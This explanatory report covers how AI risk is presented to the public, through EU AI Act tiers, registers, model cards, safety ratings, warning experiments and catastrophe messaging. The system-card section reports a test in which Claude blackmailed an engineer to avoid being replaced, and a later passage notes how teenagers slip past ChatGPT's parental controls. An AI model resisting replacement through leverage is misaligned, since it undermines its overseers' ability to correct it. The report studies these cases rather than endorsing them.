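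A school could have an AI system in every layer:

| Layer | Example | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (red) | Software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces during class | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons |
| High risk (orange) | Software that grades written exams | Requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Limited risk (yellow) | A chatbot that answers parents' questions | Requires that people know they are dealing with a machine |
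| Minimal risk (green) | A spam filter for the school's email | Encourages voluntary codes of conduct |

Christakis and Karathanasis (2024), in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, trace the pyramid to slides that Commission officials used in 2021. They think that how high a layer sits shows how serious the risk is, and its width shows how many AI applications belong there. The wide green base showed companies worried about overregulation that the law would leave most AI alone. A citizen could easily take it to mean that someone has checked most AI and found it safe.

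### What the pyramid leaves out

Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the pyramid misdescribes the law by suggesting that each system belongs in one layer and follows that layer's rules. The main problem is the yellow layer, which covers the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This duty applies to any system that talks to people, whatever its tier, so a high-risk system can have it in addition to its other duties.

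A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would belong in both the orange and yellow levels of the pyramid. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the chatbot's maker has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Because the chatbot converses with people, the maker also has to ensure that applicants know it is a machine. If it also inferred applicants' emotions from their voices, that function would normally be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment.

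A third set of duties may apply, because many chatbots run on a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, and the Act has separate rules for the companies that develop such models. These companies have to document the model and adopt a copyright policy, among other things. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect society as a whole.

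The Commission drew its pyramid before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed. Specialists disagree about where these models belong. Christakis and Karathanasis put those with systemic risk just below the high-risk layer in their own version of the pyramid. Gasiola leaves all general-purpose models out of the classification because their rules apply alongside it. A newcomer can't clearly tell from the Commission's pyramid where ChatGPT belongs, although it is one of the AI products people are most likely to know.

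Another group of systems has no layer. A company whose product falls within a high-risk area can decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company then avoids most of the high-risk duties, but it still has to register the product and document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see. These rules are stricter than those for a spam filter and lighter than those for exam-grading software.

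The term "high risk" is also misleading. It is a legal status that legislators gave to whole categories of use in advance, which Gasiola calls an abstract risk assessment. A concrete assessment would cover a particular product and where it is used. Two exam-grading programs would both be high-risk even if one gave the wrong grade once in 1,000 papers and the other once in 10.

"Minimal risk" is even less informative, because it covers everything that doesn't fit another category. Gasiola points out that the Act has no procedure for moving a product out of this group if it proves dangerous in a particular setting. Weapons are also missing from the pyramid, but only because the Act excludes military AI.

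### In defence of the pyramid

Without a simple picture, readers have to work through a very long law. The draft that Christakis and Karathanasis worked from was 252 pages long, and they had met many practitioners who felt lost in it. In response, they kept the idea of a pyramid but drew a more detailed one. Gasiola also accepts that visual tools can help both laypeople and experts understand complex rules.

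The Commission's pyramid is a useful introduction because it shows that the Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most alone. This corrects the belief that Europe has banned AI or regulates all of it alike. The pyramid also shows that the use matters more than the technology. The same language model could write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use would be high-risk.

Gasiola replaces the pyramid with a diagram of yes-or-no questions. In his example, a university uses AI to decide which applicants to admit. The first question is whether the Act bans this, which it doesn't. The second is whether the system is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or helps keep such a product safe. It is neither, so the third question is whether the use is on the list of critical areas. University admissions are, so the last question is whether this system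 poses a significant risk. If it does, it is high-risk; otherwise, it belongs to the group that the pyramid omits.

This is more accurate, and it would help a company's lawyer. But an applicant can't answer questions about product-safety law and has no access to the university's evidence about the risk. Three simpler questions would probably serve the public better. Is this use banned? Does the system help make an important decision about me? Am I dealing with a machine? More than one answer can be yes, so the questions allow for overlapping duties.

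They could also help readers act. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national supervisory authority. The pyramid shows neither right, although a rejected applicant would need to know about both.

### What the public made of 48 systems

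*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people judge AI systems as the law does. It uses three risk tiers (unacceptable, high and minimal) because Gasiola does not regard transparency duties as a tier.

Two of the researchers first listed 158 possible uses of AI, drawing on EU documents and their own experience. Two legal scholars then classified them and removed any that they could not place clearly. The final list had 48 systems:

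- 12 minimal-risk systems, such as one that summarises books and one that answers emails without human help.
- 26 high-risk systems, such as one that grades exams and one that decides which employees to promote.
- 10 prohibited systems, such as one that infers students' emotions in class and one that uses people's personalities to estimate for the police whether they will commit a crime.

The survey company Qualtrics recruited adults in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, with quotas for age and gender. The researchers analysed 1,413 responses (the abstract gives 1,421), between 330 and 386 from each country, after removing people who failed attention or comprehension checks. The participants' average age was almost 51, and about 80% had no background in computing.

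Participants read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and answered a question about each. They then read one-sentence descriptions of four systems chosen at random from the 48. The descriptions did not mention a tier. For each system, they rated the risk to 13 rights and values, including health, equal treatment, a fair trial and democracy. The scale ran from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). A pilot had shown that people misunderstood terms such as "rule of law", so the researchers used plainer wording.

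After rating each system, participants chose whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or not regulated. For the last of their four systems, they also rated the importance of ten requirements from the Act. On average, about 118 people judged each system.

People saw moderate risk in systems of every tier. Average scores across all 48 systems ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. Lima and colleagues write that if people had judged as the Act does, prohibited systems would have scored around 6, high-risk ones between 3 and 5, and minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. That would have put prohibited and minimal-risk systems at least four points apart, but the largest gap they found was 0.67, for the right to liberty. For most of the rights and values, scores for prohibited and high-risk systems did not differ significantly.

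Most participants wanted systems in every tier to be regulated but not banned. Even for some of the systems that the Act prohibits, only about one in four wanted a ban. Participants also considered the Act's requirements almost as important for minimal-risk systems as for high-risk ones. The results were similar in all four countries.

### Misunderstanding, disagreement or a product of the survey?

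Lima and colleagues suggest that people may not distinguish between the risks of different systems, and that better education about AI could help. But we can only say that people misunderstand AI risk if there is a correct answer to compare their beliefs with, and the tiers aren't one, because they are legislators' decisions about categories of use. Participants also didn't see the tiers or the pyramid, so the study can't show whether people understand either.

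The rating task probably explains much of the similarity between the scores. Each person gave 52 risk ratings, 13 for each of four systems, based on four short sentences. It is hard to say how much risk a program that summarises books poses to "your access to a fair trial", and someone who is unsure may choose the middle of the scale. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured very different versions of a system or struggled to tell the rights apart.

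The descriptions may also have made prohibited systems seem milder than the law describes them. The Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers left this harm out of their description because mentioning it might have pushed people towards a ban. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left out much of the reason for the prohibition.

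Other distinctions depend on a few words. Software that estimates for the police whether someone will become a victim of crime is high-risk, while software that uses personality to estimate whether someone will commit a crime is prohibited. Few people would place the two in different tiers unless they knew the law.

The survey's design is unlikely to fully explain why ratings were moderate and varied little between uses. Participants did rate prohibited systems as somewhat riskier than minimal-risk ones for most rights, so the scale could detect differences. Earlier studies of AI in health, justice, transport and the media also found a similar pattern.

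The answers about regulation are better evidence of a real disagreement with the Act. In the Commission's 2020 public consultation, 55% of businesses but only 39% of citizens agreed that mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. The 406 citizens who replied had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical, but their answers, like those in the survey, suggest that many people want some basic rules for all AI.

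It is less clear how far this conflicts with the law, because "regulated in some way" could mean anything from a label to a licence. Someone who wants an email assistant to protect personal data, for example, wants something that EU data protection law already requires, whatever the assistant's tier under the AI Act. Researchers could learn more by asking people which rules they want for a particular product and then telling them which ones already exist. To test the pyramid itself, researchers would need to show it to people and ask them to explain what it means for that product.

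### NIST's framework gives no verdict

American organisations often use a different kind of guide. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and it does not sort AI systems into tiers. It sets out four functions for an organisation that builds or uses AI. If a hospital were considering a chatbot to advise patients on whether they need an appointment, it could apply them as follows:

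1. **Govern.** The hospital decides who is responsible for the chatbot, what its policies are and who can stop the project. This function supports the other three.
2. **Map.** Staff work out what the chatbot is for, which patients it could affect and what might go wrong, such as a failure to recognise the signs of a stroke.
3. **Measure.** They test how often such failures happen, check whether some groups of patients get worse advice, and keep monitoring the chatbot after it goes into use.
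4. **Manage.** They decide which risks to deal with first and how. They might add a human check, restrict the chatbot to simple questions or decide not to use it.

NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Two hospitals could both follow the framework carefully and find that the same chatbot misses one emergency in 500, but only one might decide to launch it. NIST does not certify the result, so a patient who reads that a hospital "follows the NIST framework" learns something about how the hospital makes decisions, but not whether the chatbot is safe.

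This design makes sense for an organisation, which knows its own patients and staff better than a federal agency does. But the framework doesn't rate any system for the public, who have to rely on the organisation to publish what it found. Patients could still use the framework to work out what to ask, such as who is responsible for the chatbot, whether the hospital tested it on people like them, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

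### Looking up a system in a public register

A public register should help people find out whether a particular organisation uses AI, and for what, which they cannot learn from a risk tier or a framework. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first such registers in September 2020. An entry describes what a system does, the data it uses, how people supervise it and how the city deals with risks such as discrimination. It also includes a contact for residents.

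One of Amsterdam's first entries covered parking control. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks whether the driver has paid. If it finds no record of payment, a human inspector looks for an explanation, such as a driver unloading goods, before the city issues a fine. Someone who has been fined could learn from the entry how the decision was made and where a mistake might have occurred.

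Both registers opened with only a handful of systems. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the idea that other governments should treat the registers as a model. They warned of "ethics theater", in which a city publishes a small selection of its systems and makes AI look ordinary, even though governments' use of such systems in welfare has done serious harm. When a register is partial, a resident who doesn't find a system in it can't tell whether the city uses that system.

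The United Kingdom has a common format for national and local bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record begins with a short description for the general public. A longer part covers who is responsible, why the organisation uses the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses, and what the risks are. For example, the Food Standards Agency published a record on a tool that helps councils decide which food businesses to inspect first by predicting which are likely to have poor hygiene.

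In February 2024, the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were available in January 2025, though departments have published more since. The requirement covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Local councils and police forces can publish records but don't have to, so many decisions that affect people's daily lives may be missing.

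The EU's register has a wider legal basis. According to the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, companies that develop or sell high-risk systems must register them, and public administrations must register their use of them. A company's entry must include its contact details, the product's name and purpose, a brief account of the data and how the system works, and the countries where it is available. It usually also includes the instructions for use. A public administration adds a summary of how its use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

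The Commission's page says the database gives "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", which overstates its coverage. Most AI systems are not high-risk and don't have to appear, and some security-related entries are visible only to supervisory authorities. The page is also headed "POC", a common abbreviation of "proof of concept", which suggests the database is still a trial version.

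For many people, the most important gap is that private companies that use AI do not have to register. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says they may do so voluntarily. A job applicant could therefore look up the company that makes a screening program, but she might have to ask the employer that rejected her whether it uses the program.

Little is known about how citizens use any of these registers. The recital calls for the EU database to be free, understandable and searchable by keyword. These are good aims, but people may still not visit it. In 2021, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the research company BritainThinks asked members of the public what information they wanted about the use of algorithms in public services. Participants knew little about the subject. They wanted short, clear information for everyone and more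 detail for experts and people with a particular interest, and the British standard adopted this two-part structure.

People can only search a register if they know it exists and suspect that an organisation has used AI. A link in the letter announcing a decision would reach them when they need it. Registers may also help people indirectly, since a journalist or campaigner can compare entries and find a problem that no single applicant would notice.

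### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

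The main reason was that neither the technical standards companies need nor the national authorities that will supervise them were ready in time. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply only once it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

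| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and access to public benefits |
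| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The chatbot that interviews job applicants therefore already has to identify itself as a machine, but most of the duties it has as a high-risk system begin more than a year later. The pyramid has no dates, so a reader could easily think all the protections it shows are in place.

Some products will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a company lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Until then, it can keep selling new copies. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2029 that the law classes as high-risk but that doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

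The date for registration is less certain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a press report that the date appears to have moved to the second half of 2027. According to the same report, the Omnibus did not postpone the article that contains the duty to register, which could mean that companies have had to register since August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duty seems hard to enforce, so a full database is unlikely before December 2027.

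The Omnibus also shortened the entries for products that companies have exempted from the high-risk tier. The European Parliament and Council describe registering these products as crucial for public accountability, but they no longer require the list of countries where a product is available or the company's short summary of why it considers the product not to be high-risk. The entry must still name the legal exception that the company relies on, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, but only the authorities can demand the full reasoning.

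## Do model documents, ratings and warnings help people judge a product?

A legal tier applies to a whole class of systems, and a register entry mostly describes what one system is for. Someone choosing a chatbot also wants to know how well that product works and where it tends to fail. Its maker usually has the best evidence of this, and AI developers have had a standard format for publishing it since 2019.

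### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card's nine sections cover basic details (such as the version), intended uses, factors that might affect performance (such as a person's age), measures of performance, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the card should fit on a page or two.

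One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. It breaks down the model's errors by age and gender, and shows that the model often classified older men as smiling when they were not. A non-expert could use this information to understand, for example, why a phone that used the model to choose the best family photo kept picking ones in which their grandfather wasn't smiling.

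Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help developers compare models, regulators decide what to ask, and potential users choose. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. The cards also rely on the honesty of whoever fills them in.

Many model cards lack important information about risks and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 17.4% had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations, as Zhou and colleagues note. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a little improvement. It examined 100 cards from the same site, which often mentioned limitations and safety tests but rarely described them in depth. More than 90% covered the model's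 architecture, while roughly 60% listed uses the model was not suitable for, which is probably the information a non-expert most needs.

### System cards

Companies that sell the most capable models now often publish system cards, which are much longer and also cover the safeguards around a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. The model is several generations old, but its card is a good example of the difficulty because one of its findings became international news.

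In that test, Claude worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, Claude tried to blackmail him, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail him or accept being replaced. Readers who saw only the percentage had to work out that it was a share of runs of one artificial test and did not measure how often Claude threatened its customers.

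Most of the card dealt with harmful requests, hidden goals, weapons and cyberattacks. Outside researchers need that detail, but someone who wanted to ask Claude about a medicine could not have learned from the card how often Claude got such questions wrong.

Other important information is scattered across documents that few customers will read. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that reviewers had to consult more than 31 official policies, plus blog posts and marketing material, to find out how OpenAI protects teenagers' data. Few parents would do that, so it makes sense for an outside organisation to examine the evidence and condense it into a rating.

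### Ratings for families

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films and games for parents, also rates AI products. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tests them by posing as children and teenagers. Its researchers and advisers, including specialists in child development, mental health and education, judge each product against eight principles, such as safety, fairness and responsible use of data. They also test for up to five "Red Lines", severe harms such as helping with suicide or reinforcing delusions.

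Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how the institute chooses among five ratings, from "Minimal" to "Unacceptable". The institute uses a risk matrix, but doesn't simply multiply likelihood by severity. A severe harm makes a product "Unacceptable" even if it is "infrequent", while a negligible harm that is sure to happen is rated only "Low". The overall rating is not an average, because that would let good results on homework offset failures in a crisis.

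One of the latest assessments covers ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings and features that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for everyone under 18. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made.

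The test results are more mixed than the rating. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the share of crisis replies with a helpline number fell from 33% to 23% after the launch, but that the share encouraging the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused either change.

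Parents could learn a lot from the full assessment. A teenager can leave the tutoring mode a parent has scheduled by deleting "@study" from a message, and can avoid a scheduled shutdown by changing the device's time zone. The testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

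OpenAI disputes the alert test. It told the testers that alerts start working about three hours after a parent links an account, and told Engadget that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but didn't say how many in its note on the dispute. Either way, the absence of an alert doesn't tell a parent that all is well.

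Google raised a broader objection when the institute rated the AI answers in its search engine "Unacceptable" in July 2026. It called many of the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" and unlike the way people normally search, as Android Authority's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026) reported. Testing how a product handles a rare crisis requires unusual prompts. Such tests show how often the product fails in a crisis, but not how often children have a crisis while using it. The matrix requires an estimate of how likely a harm is, which depends on both rates. Common Sense Media states that its ratings are expert judgements, not the output of a formula.

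A one-word rating also hides differences between products. In September 2026, Perplexity, an AI search service, got the same overall rating as ChatGPT, the lowest available. According to Infobae's *Perplexity tiene fallas de privacidad y contenido inapropiado* (2026), it failed on four of the five Red Lines and scored "High" or "Unacceptable" on all eight principles. ChatGPT failed on three Red Lines and scored "Moderate" on two principles. Grok and a group of AI toys also have the lowest rating. Because even an infrequent severe failure is enough for that rating, it is more useful as a warning than as a way to choose between chatbots.

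Parents also can't safely compare ratings from different years. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement* (2024) rated Anthropic's Claude "minimal" risk, but by May 2026 its rating was "moderate". The product had changed, but the institute had also made its tests harder.

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The institute discloses that it takes industry money and says it has full editorial independence. ChatGPT received the worst rating despite the OpenAI Foundation's support, but a parent comparing ChatGPT with Claude should know that the institute has funders tied to both products.

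### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies instead of products. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven experts in AI and its governance judged them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey replies from five of the companies. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

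| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade doesn't show how these areas differ. Meta came fourth overall, but did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which ranked below it. Each area counts equally towards the total, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute publishes only their average grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

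A company's grade is also a poor guide to its products. OpenAI ranks second in the index, but Common Sense Media considers ChatGPT unacceptable for children. Both ratings can be right, because the index gives companies credit for things like whistleblower protection and outside testing for dangerous abilities. Even its grade for current harms depends largely on standard tests of models, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that these tests miss much of the harm people experience. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves, or easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good ones private.

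Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the index penalises developers of open models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some force, because one indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have their own copy. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Mistral also ignored repeated requests to complete the survey (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

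Axios also points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action against catastrophic AI risk. That is a reason to read the grades as the judgement of people with a particular concern, though it would be hard to find a specialist with no opinion on the subject. Two of the indicators are more problematic, because a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could decline to do either and still be careful about its products.

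### Testing a fuller warning

Most people who use a chatbot will never see a card or a rating, only a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In an experiment with 500 American adults, published in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning is more effective.

The researchers divided participants at random into five groups. The 116 people in one group saw only the warning "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and showed a sample health conversation with a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, someone writes that they and their partner are thinking about starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

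Two of the four versions of the cards drew on a general list of language-model risks, and the other two drew on a list specific to health. One version of each kind also explained how the risks arise, for example that a chatbot generates its answers from probabilities and often can't trace them to a source.

All participants then viewed the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards, they answered questions on three subjects:

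- **Trust.** They rated 11 statements about AI assistants and health from 1 to 5, such as whether they would feel comfortable acting on the information.
- **Preference by task.** For five kinds of task, they rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and using an ordinary web search. The researchers subtracted the second rating from the first.
- **Confidence.** They rated how confident they were in deciding when and whether to use a chatbot for health information.

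Average trust was 3.13 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who read the cards. The researchers report an effect size of d = -0.45, meaning that average trust was lower among card readers by 0.45 times the typical spread of individual answers (about 0.9 points). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a random person who read the cards would trust chatbots less than a random person who saw only the disclaimer. The difference is real, but the two groups' answers still overlap a great deal.

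Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = -0.26), although every version used examples about health. Adding an explanation of how the risks arise may have lowered trust slightly further, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main test.

None of the versions made people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the cards would raise confidence.

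The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group saw a warning. The people who read the cards also had to rate how important each one was and spent longer thinking about risk, so the cards' content may not explain the whole drop in trust.

### Who changed their minds, and about what

Participants first answered two factual questions about AI. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with little knowledge, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed people. The cards raised confidence only among people who already knew more. People who dislike effortful thinking became less confident after reading them.

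Zhou and colleagues regard the drop in trust as a correction. That is plausible, but they infer it from the attitudes of better-informed people, not from how accurate chatbots are. They also looked for several differences between people, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance. The link between knowledge and confidence is statistically the strongest, and it suggests that the people who most needed help with the decision got the least from the cards.

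The effect also varied by task. The table shows how far the cards moved people's preference away from chatbots and towards a web search.

| Task | Effect size (d) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | -0.30 | Yes |
| Answering medical questions | -0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support | -0.25 | Borderline |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | -0.11 | No |
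| Emotional companionship | -0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred a chatbot to a web search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lonely people value an immediate, uncritical reply, and can feel that benefit more easily than the risks. The comparison may also have favoured the chatbot. A web search is a reasonable alternative for a question about diabetes, but a lonely person's real alternatives are a friend, a relative or a helpline.

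Participants' comments help explain why lower trust did not lead to greater confidence. Many concluded they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some dismissed the examples because their own chatbot seemed better, and one mentioned paying $20 a month for it. Others came away with false beliefs, including one person who thought, after reading a card about privacy, that the chatbot could retrieve a real patient's medical records.

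The researchers took the cards' wording largely unchanged from taxonomies written for specialists, so plainer cards might work better. Participants also read the cards only once, and the effect may fade with daily use.

### Labels that reassure

Unlike warnings, trust labels and certificates can increase people's trust in AI products. A label might show that a product meets a standard for trustworthy AI, much as a mark on a toaster shows that it meets an electrical standard. Zhou and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026. Christina Pfeuffer found that labels made people trust AI products more, accept them more and intend more strongly to use them. These effects depended on how much people already knew about AI. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that certification raised trust before people had used a system and made them less vigilant, though the effect also depended on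 what happened once they began using it.

Higher trust is a good result if the product deserves it. People can't test every toaster, and a certificate from a competent laboratory spares them the trouble. But a general-purpose chatbot may pass a test on one task and fail at another. A certificate for data security is no evidence that the chatbot can interpret a blood test. If the label makes people less watchful in general, they may miss errors that the certifier never looked for.

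A label therefore needs to state what the certifier tested and for which use. Even then, people may remember that a product has a label but forget what the label covers.

### When a warning informs a decision

A warning about smoking implies that people should stop, but "AI can make mistakes" doesn't imply a clear action, because the same chatbot may be excellent at explaining a medical term and poor at judging whether chest pain is an emergency. Zhou and colleagues argue that people form trust in a chatbot as a whole but decide whether to rely on it one task at a time. They add that nobody can reliably estimate how often a given prompt leads to harm, so warnings are most useful when they describe where harm is likely.

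A warning about a chatbot's answer is more likely to inform a decision if it appears when someone is about to decide, identifies what could be wrong with that answer, and offers a practical way to check it. For a question about medicine, it might read: "This chatbot doesn't know what else you take. Ask a pharmacist before you change the dose." Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of design but did not test it. In earlier experiments that they cite, permanent disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain phrases sometimes reduced overreliance, but the results varied by task and user. Explanations of an AI system's answers often made people rely on it more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

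Measuring trust alone doesn't show whether a warning is useful or merely puts people off. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people follow 90% of its answers regardless of quality. They act on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A warning that makes them follow only 60% of answers, right or wrong, would prevent six mistakes but also make them ignore 24 more right answers. Another warning might teach them to spot 12 of those 18 wrong answers while still acting on all 72 right ones. The first warning would probably lower trust more, so it could easily look better in a survey of attitudes.

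## How is the risk of catastrophe presented to general audiences, and to what effect?

Nobody can show the public a past case in which AI escaped human control and killed large numbers of people, so anyone explaining that risk has to rely on argument. A warning about health advice from chatbots, by contrast, can quote a real reply that was wrong.

The usual argument that AI could be catastrophic has three steps, which *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. First, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. Second, this "intelligence explosion" produces superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Third, the superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours, and by pursuing them it kills us or leaves us powerless. Readers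 have to judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and differences in their estimates compound. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance gets about 51% for the whole argument, while someone who gives each 40% gets about 6%.

Specialists disagree widely too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but some researchers gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

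Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe other psychological obstacles. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in a story about extinction to connect with their own lives.

### Who makes this material, and for whom

Communicators have tried to get around these problems in very different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence at length, while other experts sign short public statements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026) and IMD's *AI Safety Clock* are symbols of how close danger is supposed to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a story, and the website AISafety.info answers questions.

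| Format | Who makes it | Intended readers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with an advisory panel that governments and international bodies nominate | Policymakers | Summarise the evidence without recommending policies |
| Expert statements | Researchers and AI company staff | Governments and the public | Show that informed people are worried |
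| Doomsday Clock | A board of scientists and security specialists | The public, policymakers and scientists | Prompt action on several global threats |
| AI Safety Clock | A business school | The public, policymakers and business leaders | Raise awareness of uncontrolled AI |
| AI 2027 | A small forecasting group | A wide audience | Make one possible future concrete |
| AISafety.info | Volunteers and editors | Newcomers | Answer common questions and objections |

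### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, from February 2026. That edition is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), so most non-experts will probably read only the executive summary or someone else's account of the report.

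The executive summary is fairly readable. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems can't cause this but are improving in relevant skills, such as working independently. They also separate harms that already have good evidence, such as scams, from those that depend on future systems. A reader who has seen only headlines about extinction could learn a lot from that distinction.

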